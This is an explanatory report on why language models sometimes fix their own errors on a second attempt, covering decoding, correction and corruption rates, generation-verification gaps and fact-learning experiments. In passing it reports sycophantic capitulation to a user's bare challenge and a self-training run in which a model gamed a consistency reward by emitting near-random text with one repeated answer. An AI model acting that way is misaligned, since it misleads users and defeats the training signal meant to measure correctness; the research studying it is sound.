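# Why language models can catch on a second attempt the errors they made on the first

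## What changes between a first and a second attempt

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question by writing a small piece at a time, and the answer is sometimes wrong. When a person or another program asks the model to look again, it sometimes rejects or repairs its error. Researchers call this self-correction. This report calls it *unaided* self-correction (many papers use "intrinsic") when the model gets no help from a tool, reference text, person or second model. A failed software test, a retrieved document or the right answer counts as external feedback.

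*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, had to calculate how much Christina would spend on gift bags for a party. She invited 16 friends, but a quarter of them would not come, so she needed 0.75 bags per invited guest, at $2 a bag. GPT-3.5 subtracted the four absentees from the guest list and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absentees twice and gave 9 bags and $18. The researchers then wrote, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." GPT-3.5 replied that it had made a mistake, multiplied 16 by 0.75 instead, and got the correct answer of 12 bags and $24.

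GPT-3.5's new answer was right, even though it misidentified the mistake in its first attempt. It identified the error as the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the problem itself gives. The same instruction also led it to report a mistake in a correct answer. GPT-3.5 had correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When the researchers asked it to find problems with that answer, it said the calculation was wrong.

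Huang and colleagues ask why a model, if it can correct itself, does not give the right answer on the first attempt. Part of the reason is how these models produce text.

### How a model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it processes the whole conversation so far, including its own text, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A simple rule picks one token, the program appends it, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a hard question gets more computation only if the model writes more tokens before answering.

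A model also cannot delete what it has written during ordinary generation. Each token becomes part of the input to every later step, and the model's training favours continuations that fit what came before. The model can still write "that was wrong" later in the text. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of working before they answer, do this often. But the earlier words still influence the rest of the output after the correction.

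*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes asking GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 answered that it is not, and justified the answer by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). In a fresh conversation, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. On yes/no questions like this one, GPT-4 gave its verdict in the first token about 96% of the time. Testing whether a number is prime takes more steps than a model can fit into the computation behind one token, so the verdict was close to a guess and GPT-4 had to build its explanation around it. When the researchers asked for step-by-step working first, the error rate on primes fell to 10% or less.

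Whether a second attempt differs from the first also depends on how the program picks each token. Under *greedy decoding* it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that even then, changing the number of questions processed together tipped a few near-ties between tokens and moved accuracy by up to 0.3 points. Under *sampling* the program draws each token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to draw improbable tokens, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding.

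### Five things that can differ the second time

Any of five differences could account for the $24 in the gift-bag exchange, and the exchange contains all of them.

The most obvious difference between the two attempts is luck. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, so a second attempt was also a new random draw. If a model gets a question right on 40% of draws, drawing again will correct 40% of its wrong answers without any review. It will also replace 60% of its right answers with wrong ones. These effects cancel on average, so redrawing alone should not change accuracy. Experimenters can measure the effect of luck. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) describes a test in which a model goes back to the step that contains a mistake and continues from there. As a control, the researchers sent it back to a randomly chosen step. Greedy decoding removes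 luck. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used it in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* with Google's Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions, and accuracy still rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

A second attempt also gives the model more tokens to reason with, and the gain from these is easy to mistake for a benefit of checking. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, 500 hard mathematics problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens each. It solved 59.0%. Having the model check every answer raised that to 75.5%, but a first attempt with a limit of 8,192 tokens and no check reached 76.0%. Many of the original first attempts had run out of tokens. On GSM8K, an easier set of school word problems, the researchers could separate the attempts that were cut off from those that finished. Checking raised accuracy on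 the 38 cut-off attempts from 15.8% to 52.6%, but lowered it on the 1,281 finished ones from 95.7% to 94.6%. Lee kept the user's objection fixed and varied the limit on the model's reply. Qwen3-4B repaired 12.3% of its wrong answers to a broad multiple-choice exam when given 96 tokens, and 43.2% when given 1,024.

On a second attempt, the model can also process its finished answer, which did not exist when it was choosing the first word, and compute how well that answer fits the question. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to human memory, in which a person may fail to recall a name but still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. But earlier text can also make a model less likely to change its answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports an experiment on questions that the model had first answered correctly. After a bare note in favour of a wrong answer, the model got about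 28% of them wrong when the conversation contained no earlier turn, but about 2% when it contained the model's own full reasoning. Seeing its earlier reasoning also made the model less likely to correct errors. Without any advice, it corrected 8.5% of its wrong answers when its faulty reasoning was in view, compared with 29.6% when only its conclusion was.

The second prompt often gives the model a different task. Answering "What is the capital of Australia?" requires *generation*, producing an answer from scratch, while answering "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" requires *verification*, judging a given answer. A model may be better at one than the other. Its generation-verification gap is how much better it is at judging answers than at producing them, and this can be zero or negative. Kumaran and colleagues separated the two tasks by showing Gemma its answer, having it output a single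 letter for correct or incorrect, and only then asking what it believed the correct answer was. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) goes further by instructing the model, as critic, to assume neither that the proposed answer is right nor that it is wrong, and not to offer a new one.

A second attempt can also improve because the review prompt adds information that the first prompt lacked. Huang and colleagues re-examined a task on which self-correction had appeared to work, in which a model must write sentences that use 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt had not clearly stated that *all* the concepts must appear, while the review prompt asked for the missing ones. When they reran the original prompts, GPT-3.5 covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after review. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% and review lowered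 coverage to 75.1%. This suggests that the original gain came largely from explaining the task more fully in the review prompt.

Finally, the user's wording may hint at an error. "Find problems with your answer" presupposes that there are problems. Lee's objection, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", is a *bare challenge*, which suggests an error without giving a reason, an alternative answer, or any fact about the question. Developers train models on human approval, which can make the models tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. A model has capitulated if it drops an answer because of such pressure rather than because of a reason or a new check, even if the new answer is better.

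The timing of a request can also hint that an answer is wrong. In some early experiments, the program asked the model to revise only its incorrect answers. Huang and colleagues found that this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of everyday common sense from 75.8% to 89.7%. When they asked it to review every answer, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

No single experiment varies one of these five differences while holding the other four fixed, though each isolates some of them. The trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues rules out luck and involves no user objection, which suggests that the gain comes from the finished answer and the changed question. But the first answers were a few tokens long and the second ones often included some reasoning, so extra room may have contributed. Lee's comparison isolates room, but every model in it also faced an objection.

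### Counting repairs and damage

A second attempt, whatever its cause, turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. First accuracy, *a*, is the share of questions the model answered correctly at first. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of wrong first answers that become right, and the corruption rate, *k*, is the share of right first answers that become wrong.

The wrong first answers make up 1 − *a* of the whole, and a fraction *c* of them come right. The right ones make up *a*, and a fraction *k* of them go wrong. So

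change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) stresses that this is an accounting identity rather than a theory. It holds for any set of questions where both attempts were graded by the same rule. Setting the change to zero and solving for *a* gives the *break-even accuracy*, *c*/(*c* + *k*). A second attempt helps when first-attempt accuracy is below this value and does net harm when it is above.

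Take 100 questions, a correction rate of 40% and a corruption rate of 10%. The break-even accuracy is 40/50, or 80%.

| Right at first | Repaired | Broken | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 5 | 65 |
| 70 | 12 | 7 | 75 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 90 | 4 | 9 | 85 |

The review procedure is the same in every row. With 90 answers right, there are only ten errors to repair and ninety right answers to spoil, so a procedure that is four times as likely to repair an error as to spoil a right answer still ends with fewer right answers. The ratio needed to break even rises quickly with first accuracy. Reitich points out that the correction rate must be three times the corruption rate at a first accuracy of 75%, and nineteen times at 95%. Since no correction rate can exceed 100%, a model that starts at 95% cannot gain from any review that spoils more than about one right answer in nineteen.

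*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 openly available models on revising their answers without help. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B first answered about 89% of 3,270 yes/no reading questions correctly. On review it fixed 122 answers and broke 159, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. It had fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers (the correction rate) and broken 5.4% of its right ones (the corruption rate). At those rates, revision lowers accuracy for a model that starts above about 86.5%, as this one did. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B had the same correction rate on the GSM8K math word problems and a higher corruption rate, 19.1%, but it gained 25.5 points because it had started at 17.4%.

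That 17.4% is suspiciously low, since Huang and colleagues got 62% from Llama-2, an older though larger Meta model, on a sample of the same problems. Many first answers may have been cut off or written in a form that the grading program could not read, and some of the "repairs" may only have been a second chance to state an answer properly. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this effect in other models. They separated the change in accuracy on questions where both answers were readable from the change on questions where only one was. The second part was larger where a noticeable share of first answers was unreadable. They also forced a readable answer out of working that the model had already written, which closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the part from questions where both answers were readable. An accurately counted correction rate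 can therefore be a poor measure of reasoning.

Before-and-after scores alone do not show how often a model corrects its wrong answers or how often it changes right answers to wrong ones. In one of the tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Reitich calculates that GPT-4 may have corrected none of its nine errors and changed eight right answers to wrong ones, or corrected all nine and changed seventeen. The correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

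### Asking again and again

If one review takes 70 right answers to 75, it is natural to ask for another. Suppose *c* and *k* stay the same from round to round. After each round the right answers consist of those that survived and those that the review has just repaired:

new accuracy = *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

If the model keeps revising its answers at the same rates, accuracy settles at *c*/(*c* + *k*) wherever it started. This is the break-even accuracy, where repairs and damage balance. Each round multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − *c* − *k*. With *c* at 40% and *k* at 10%, the multiplier is one half, so a model that starts at 70% goes to 75%, 77.5% and 78.75% on its way to 80%, while one that starts at 90% falls to 85% and 82.5% on its way to the same level. As long as right answers have any chance of going wrong, more rounds will not bring accuracy to 100%.

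In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula and compared it with five rounds of actual revision across eight models and eight sets of questions. Rates estimated from a single round closely predicted the later rounds. In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the same limit by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two states of a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one.

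There is reason to expect the assumption of constant rates to fail, though, because questions differ. The errors that survive a first review are likely to be harder to correct, so the correction rate should fall from round to round. The procedure that Yang and colleagues tested also makes constant rates more plausible, because it gave the model only its latest answer and not the whole history. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that over as many as five passes of revision, the gain in information dropped almost to zero after the first pass.

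### What changes at random look like

A model might also change its answers at random. On a question with four options, a random change corrects a wrong answer one time in three, since one of the three remaining options is correct, but it always makes a correct answer wrong.

Suppose such a model starts with 70 right answers out of 100 and changes 30% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right. It changes 21 right answers, all of which become wrong, and 9 wrong answers, 3 of which become right. The score drops from 70 to 52, but to a user who saw only the three corrected answers, the model would appear to have caught its own mistakes. In the terms above, *c* is 10% and *k* is 30%, and repeated rounds bring the score toward 10/40, or 25%, the score of blind guessing.

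So a changed answer doesn't by itself show that the model detected an error. One sign of detection is that the model changes its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Llama-3.1-70B did this on the yes/no questions. With only two options, changing a wrong answer always corrects it, so the model's rates show that it changed 35% of its wrong answers and about 5% of its right ones. Random flipping would have made these two percentages equal. Although the review lowered the model's score, the pattern of changes shows that something in its processing distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

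Finding the right replacement is a further ability. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested it by telling five models which of their answers to four-option questions were wrong, without revealing the right ones. Guessing among the other three options would have repaired 33.3% of the errors, and most of the models repaired fewer. They may still have known something useful, because the questions a model gets wrong are its hardest ones, and its second choice may be another tempting error. But a repair rate of 30% on such a test is no evidence of knowledge, whereas the same rate would be impressive on open questions, where a random change almost never lands on the right answer.

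The two rates also depend on the procedure and the set of questions, not just on the model. Zhang kept the first answers of 11 models fixed and changed only the wording of the request for a review. Stronger encouragement to switch produced more additional corruptions than corrections. In Lee's tests, the same model faced the same objection with the same room to reply, and its corruption rate was 13.6% on one exam and 3.6% on another. Even a different mix of the same kind of question can make a forecast less accurate. Reitich measured the rates for a model that solved arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's working. Rates pooled over five levels of difficulty predicted accuracy on new problems from the same mix to within 0.8 percentage points on average, but the average error was 7.1 points for sets made up of a single level.

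## Theory: why checking an answer can be easier than producing it

A language model can tell some of its wrong answers from its right ones, yet this ability did not prevent the errors in the first place. The usual explanation is that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Theorists have offered several arguments for this, which rest on different assumptions and apply to different kinds of question.

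### Search problems

The oldest argument comes from the theory of computation. Take three statements, A, B and C, each either true or false, and this formula:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B) and (not B or C) and (not A or not C)

The task is to find truth values that make every bracket true. Suppose someone proposes that A is false and that B and C are true. The first bracket holds because B is true, the second because A is false, the third because C is true and the fourth because A is false, so the proposal works. Someone without a proposal has to search among the eight possible combinations of true and false. If they start with all three statements true and work down the list, they try four combinations that fail before reaching this one.

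Eight combinations are easy to try, but each additional statement doubles the number, so *n* statements allow 2^*n* combinations. With 100 statements, there are about 10^30. Checking one proposed combination against a formula with 400 brackets of three statements each still takes at most 1,200 look-ups.

Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, and nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. The P versus NP question asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. It is still open, so the advantage of checking here is a well-supported conjecture. The conjecture concerns the hardest cases. Existing programs solve many large formulas in practice, and a fast method exists for all formulas with at most two statements per bracket.

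Many tasks do not have answers that are easier to check than to produce. No single combination of values can prove that a formula has no solution, and no known check of such a claim is always short. If a model answers a word problem with only "12 bags", checking the answer mostly means solving the problem again.

A reader can check written working line by line. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a solution as a chain of deductions from premises to conclusion. Generating a solution requires finding a complete valid chain, while verifying one requires only checking that each step follows. For example, one multiplication refutes GPT-4's claim that 13 × 745 = 9677, whereas establishing that 9677 is prime by trial division takes 25 divisions. But an easy check helps only if the model has learned the procedure and carries it out correctly, which complexity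 theory does not address.

### Recognition and recall

Facts need a different explanation, because a fact such as the capital of Australia can't be worked out by searching through combinations. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) draws the same parallel with human memory as Kumaran and colleagues, and adds a general result from statistics that learning a boundary between two classes is usually easier than learning the full distribution of the data.

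Checking can also be easier because a verdict is a choice between two short options, while an answer is a sequence of tokens that must all be right. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would get a ten-token answer right only about 60% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, because once a model has written the first half of "Canberra", the second half is nearly certain. The argument is therefore stronger for long answers than for single names.

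A yes/no format also makes guessing easier, which can make a model seem better at checking answers than at producing them. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly and then labels all its answers "wrong". Its verdicts are 80% accurate, four times its score at answering, even though giving them required no knowledge. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of the best constant verdict. If one candidate answer in ten is false, a verifier gets credit only for accuracy above 90%.

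The difficulty of checking also depends on which wrong answers the model has to reject. "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. When a model reviews its own work, the wrong answers are ones it was inclined to produce, so they are more like "London". A high score at rejecting errors an experimenter made up may therefore overstate how well the model would catch its own.

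A model also cannot recognise a fact that never appeared in its training data, and it can both recall and recognise one that appeared very often. Any advantage for checking should therefore be limited to facts that appeared in training, but not very often. Training experiments by Davidson and colleagues support this, and measurements inside models suggest partly separate signals for answering and judging.

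### The "Is-It-Valid" reduction

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a mathematical link between a model's errors and its ability to classify statements as valid. The proof is a reduction, which means it turns one problem into another. Here it turns any text generator into a classifier.

The proof starts from a set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. A base model, meaning one that has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training, gives each statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors, which is how often it would produce one. The researchers then define a test. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors drawn at random with equal chances. The classifier accepts a statement if the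 model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The share of test items it gets wrong is err_iiv, for "Is-It-Valid". The result is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements per error, so it is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A question about a person's birthday has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the term is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

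The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's output lands above the probability threshold and how often the training text does. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps δ small. If δ were large, the model could fit the training text better by multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor and rescaling so that the total stays at one. A flexible enough model would learn to make that adjustment.

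With these values, a model that misclassifies 20% of the birthday test and has a δ of one percentage point must produce errors at least 38% of the time.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. Each such error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the training text often contains statements whose probability under the model is at or below the threshold. Since δ is small, the model's own output must fall there about as often. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because there are few valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|.

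The inequality also means that a model that rarely produces errors must classify well on this test. In that sense, producing valid text is at least as hard as judging it. But a particular model may still fail to spot its own errors. Suppose that, when asked for someone's birthday, a model gives one wrong date 60% of the time and the right date 40% of the time. Both dates are far above the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier accepts both and correctly rejects the other 363. The accepted wrong date makes up only about 0.14% of the test, so the classifier is almost perfect on it. Yet if the model checked its own answers with the same rule, it would approve every wrong answer it gave, which is 60% of its answers.

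This happens because the test draws errors at random, while the model produces errors to which it assigns high probability. When a model actually rechecks its answer, it uses a new prompt and new computation instead of this fixed threshold, so it may do better, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Kalai and colleagues also discuss the later stages of training, which suggest a more direct reason why a model might reject its own answer. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule a guess never scores worse than "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. A model may then state a date to which it gives a probability of only 10%. If someone asks whether that date is right, the low probability makes "no" the more likely reply. Some of the errors that models appear to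 catch may be guesses of this kind, to which the model gave a low probability from the start.

### Defining and measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as a quantity that researchers can measure. A generator *f* writes many answers to each question, and a verifier *g* scores them. The experimenter then discards the answers with low scores, or gives them less weight. If *J* stands for accuracy, then

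gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*'s answers, reweighted by *g*'s scores) − *J*(*f*'s answers).

For example, a model writes 100 answers to a question, of which 40 are right. It then scores them and keeps 50, of which 30 are right. Accuracy has risen from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If the model had kept half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero. If it had kept a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, the gap would be negative.

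When the same model both generates and checks answers, the formula measures how well it can select among those it generated. This is a narrower ability than self-correction, because the right answer has already been generated, whereas a model revising a single wrong answer must also write a better one. Selection also requires the answers to vary, so the gap is zero under greedy decoding.

A model that is 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a *relative* gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score. In the example above, the model gained 20 of a possible 60 points, so its relative gap is one third.

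Their experiments used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, most of them from 2023 and 2024, with 128 answers per question. On mathematics problems, the smallest models showed no gap, or a negative one, under nearly all the scoring methods. These included Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and Llama-2 with seven billion. They could solve some of the problems but could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones. One exception was the smallest Qwen-2 model, which showed a gap of 3.4 points in one comparison when the researchers used the probability of the word "Correct" as the score.

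When the model reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model. The researchers suggested that the gap grows linearly with the logarithm of that computation, so each tenfold increase would add about the same amount. The absolute gap showed no such trend, so whether larger models have larger gaps depends on the measure used.

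Song and colleagues also paired generators and verifiers of different sizes. The gap was larger when a more capable verifier checked the same generator, and smaller when the same verifier checked a more capable generator, presumably because that generator's errors were harder to detect. As a model that checks itself grows, it therefore gets better at checking, but its errors also get harder to detect. The rising relative gap suggests that the improvement in checking was the stronger effect for these models and problems. These results come from one generation of base models and don't establish a minimum size for self-checking today.

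### Can a second pass add anything?

An obvious objection is that both attempts use the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, so the second has no new information to draw on unless the review prompt adds some. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) connects this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing data cannot add information about its original source.

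They reply that the gain is in computation. A model may contain information that it cannot easily use when it writes one token after another. For example, a model might begin its answer with "X" 60% of the time and with "Y" 40% of the time. After "X", two continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer that starts with "X" has a probability of 30%. After "Y", only one continuation is possible, so that complete answer has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding picks "X", the more probable opening, and so misses the most probable answer.

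The model already had the information about the better answer, but finding that answer required comparing complete answers, which token-by-token writing does not do. In the worst case, finding the most probable complete answer is as hard as the satisfiability problem, while calculating the probability of an existing answer only requires multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer if that answer's probability is above one half. Below that, it can fail, as in the example.

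"Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism" defines *sharpening* as any process that shifts a model towards answers that the model itself scores highly. The score may be the probability of the whole answer, a stated confidence or a verdict on correctness. In a test of the simplest version, seven models each wrote 50 answers to every question on six tasks, and the most probable answer was kept. This often beat greedy decoding. On a set of mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones, which is why the selection could work. Models can also learn from the selected answers, so that they later produce such answers on the first attempt.

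Sharpening is limited by what the researchers call coverage, which is how much probability the model already gives the best answer. If that probability is 1 in 50, the model will need 50 draws on average to produce the answer once. If it is one in a million, selecting among samples won't work in practice. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for any method that only draws and scores answers, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the best answer. Some forms of training that deliberately explore unusual answers can do better.

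This account answers the objection in principle. It also fits the finding by Dip and colleagues that a longer first attempt did as well as a separate check, since both use more computation with the same weights. But it assumes that the answers a model scores highly tend to be true, which depends on the model and the task. If the most probable answer is a popular misconception, sharpening makes the error more frequent.

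Prolonged training on a model's own judgments can also stop the score from tracking correctness. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded those that agreed with the most common answer. On two of three sets of training problems, this worked about as well as rewarding solutions that matched the true answer. On the third set, of about 17,400 problems, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earned a high reward because the answers all agreed. Shafayat and colleagues note that the reward had always measured consistency, which went together with correctness only at the start of training.

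### Models that produce what they cannot judge

There is also evidence for the opposite pattern. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. They hypothesized that when a person and a model are equally good at producing answers to a task, the person will be clearly better at judging them.

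One test compared writing an answer with choosing the right one from a list. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people at writing and worse at choosing, and both models did so on 7. When choosing the right summary of a news article, GPT-4 scored 100% if the other options were off topic but 19% if they were subtly wrong, while people stayed accurate in both cases.

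West and colleagues also questioned models about their own text. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house and spend years "sketching designs", but then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. For this test, the researchers assumed that people can answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but did not measure this.

Their explanation is that training directly rewards a model for reproducing text and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. The results are compatible with a generation-verification gap, because a model can judge better than it writes and still judge worse than a person who writes equally well. In the image tests, the models that chose among pictures scored higher than the models that drew them, but lower than people. The result on subtly wrong summaries is a more serious problem for self-correction, since a model's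 own errors are likely to resemble the subtle options more than the absurd ones. However, GPT-4 is now an old model, and the 19% figure is no guide to current ones.

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove that detection is harder than production under certain conditions. Their learner sees true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had already shown that, from such examples alone, a learner can always reach a point after which it produces only new true statements. Karbasi and colleagues prove that, from the same examples, it is usually impossible to decide whether a generator ever produces a false statement.

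A toy case shows why. Suppose the statements are whole numbers, and either all of them are true or all but one. A learner can produce new true statements by naming ever larger unseen numbers, because it can hit the exception at most once. But suppose a detector has to decide whether a generator that outputs every whole number ever outputs a false one. If 7 has not appeared among the true examples, it may be the exception or it may appear later. An adversary who controls the order can hold 7 back until the detector reports an error, then present it and hold back another number, and so on forever, so the detector never settles on the right verdict.

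Detection becomes possible once the learner also sees false statements labelled as false. Karbasi and colleagues prove this for every countable collection of candidate languages, where each language is one possible set of all the true statements.

The impossibility result applies to a setting very different from rechecking one answer. The detector has to reach a final verdict on a generator's entire output, which may be infinite, and an adversary picks the examples. The Is-It-Valid result concerns error rates on a finite set of statements, so the two theorems are compatible. The impossibility result is mainly relevant to how a model could learn to judge answers. Correct text alone does not guarantee that ability, but real training material also includes corrections, marked exercises and human ratings, which supply labelled errors.

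### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

These arguments concern different abilities, but researchers have often grouped them under one name, the generation-verification gap. Davidson and colleagues propose distinguishing at least three kinds of gap.

A *factual* gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. Experimenters can study it cleanly because the answer is plainly right or wrong and they can trace both abilities to particular sentences in the training text. Song and colleagues doubted that such a gap exists, because a model has either learned a fact or not. When they had four sizes of Qwen-2 filter their own answers to 3,610 factual questions, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for each, although the largest model answered 41% correctly. Gemma's gain in the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues suggests that this result does not hold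 generally, but in that experiment the model could write a new answer instead of only filtering old ones.

A *computational* gap arises when checking a solution takes less computation than finding one. Researchers can easily grade the results, but the skill involved seems to draw on a large, scattered set of training examples. Song and colleagues tested this gap with 288 small (4×4) Sudoku puzzles. The Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its own answers added 17 percentage points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained practically nothing, even though medium-sized models could improve on school mathematics by the same method. After seeing these results, the researchers suggested that the models had seen many worked checks of mathematics in training but few of Sudoku. The theoretical difficulty of Sudoku concerns grids of growing size, so it predicts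 little about puzzles this small.

In an *aesthetic* gap, a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models preferred the output of stronger models to their own but could not match its quality. Measurements of this gap are much less reliable, because a correction rate requires a rule that marks each answer right or wrong, and people would not generally agree on such a rule for a poem.

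## Training experiments: facts a model can recognise before it can recall them

If exposure matters, a model should be able to recognise a fact before it can recall it. This is hard to test with real facts, because companies rarely publish their training text, and even public collections are too large for anyone to count every mention of a fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson and colleagues therefore invented facts and controlled exposure to them.

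With the help of other language models, the researchers made up 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias) and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact, 1,500 in all. One of the facts is that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, eight finished models on these sentences. The models were a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

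After every epoch (one pass through the sentences), the researchers tested generation and verification separately. For generation they asked, "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" For verification they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, which was sometimes false. The verification score averages the share of true answers accepted and the share of false answers rejected, so a model that accepts everything gets 50%. They asked each verification question in two ways, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a habit of agreeing would not help. The training text contained only statements, so the models practised neither task. Control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, showed that the models had not begun to attach the new names to everything.

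### Learning, forgetting and updating

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they learned to generate them, and for a time a model could verify them well above chance while generating almost none. The larger models learned faster. The gap between verification and generation usually closed with more training, though the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the training sentences, could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed, so it did not show these changes.

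A model at this intermediate stage might reject a wrong cure but still be unable to name the right one, Hoibalbali. On a second look, it would then notice the error but be unable to correct it unless someone else suggested the right cure.

The researchers next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to generate the invented facts fell sharply. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, ending higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts. The gap between the two abilities could therefore reopen after it had closed.

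Real facts show a similar pattern. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions and then tested it on general trivia. The share of questions it answered correctly in its own words fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts barely changed. However, much of this loss was in how the model presented its answers. In a sample of 300 questions that it had answered correctly only before the medical training, 77.3% of the failures were answers in the wrong format or with too many words. Showing the model four worked examples enabled it to answer 90% of the 300 correctly. Such presentation errors are less likely to explain the results in *The Future of Facts*, because its grading program accepted any final answer that contained the invented name.

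A model can also fail to give an answer even though it has learned the fact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a model that got 54 of 422 facts wrong. For 47 of those 54, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than any other possible answer, but gave an even higher probability to a continuation that was not an answer.

In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence with a new answer and continued training. The models soon generated the new answer and almost stopped generating the old one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. They point out that the new sentences included no statement that the old answer was wrong, and that real updates are often similar. For example, a news report about a new prime minister may not mention the previous one. A model in this state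 may approve an outdated answer when asked to check it.

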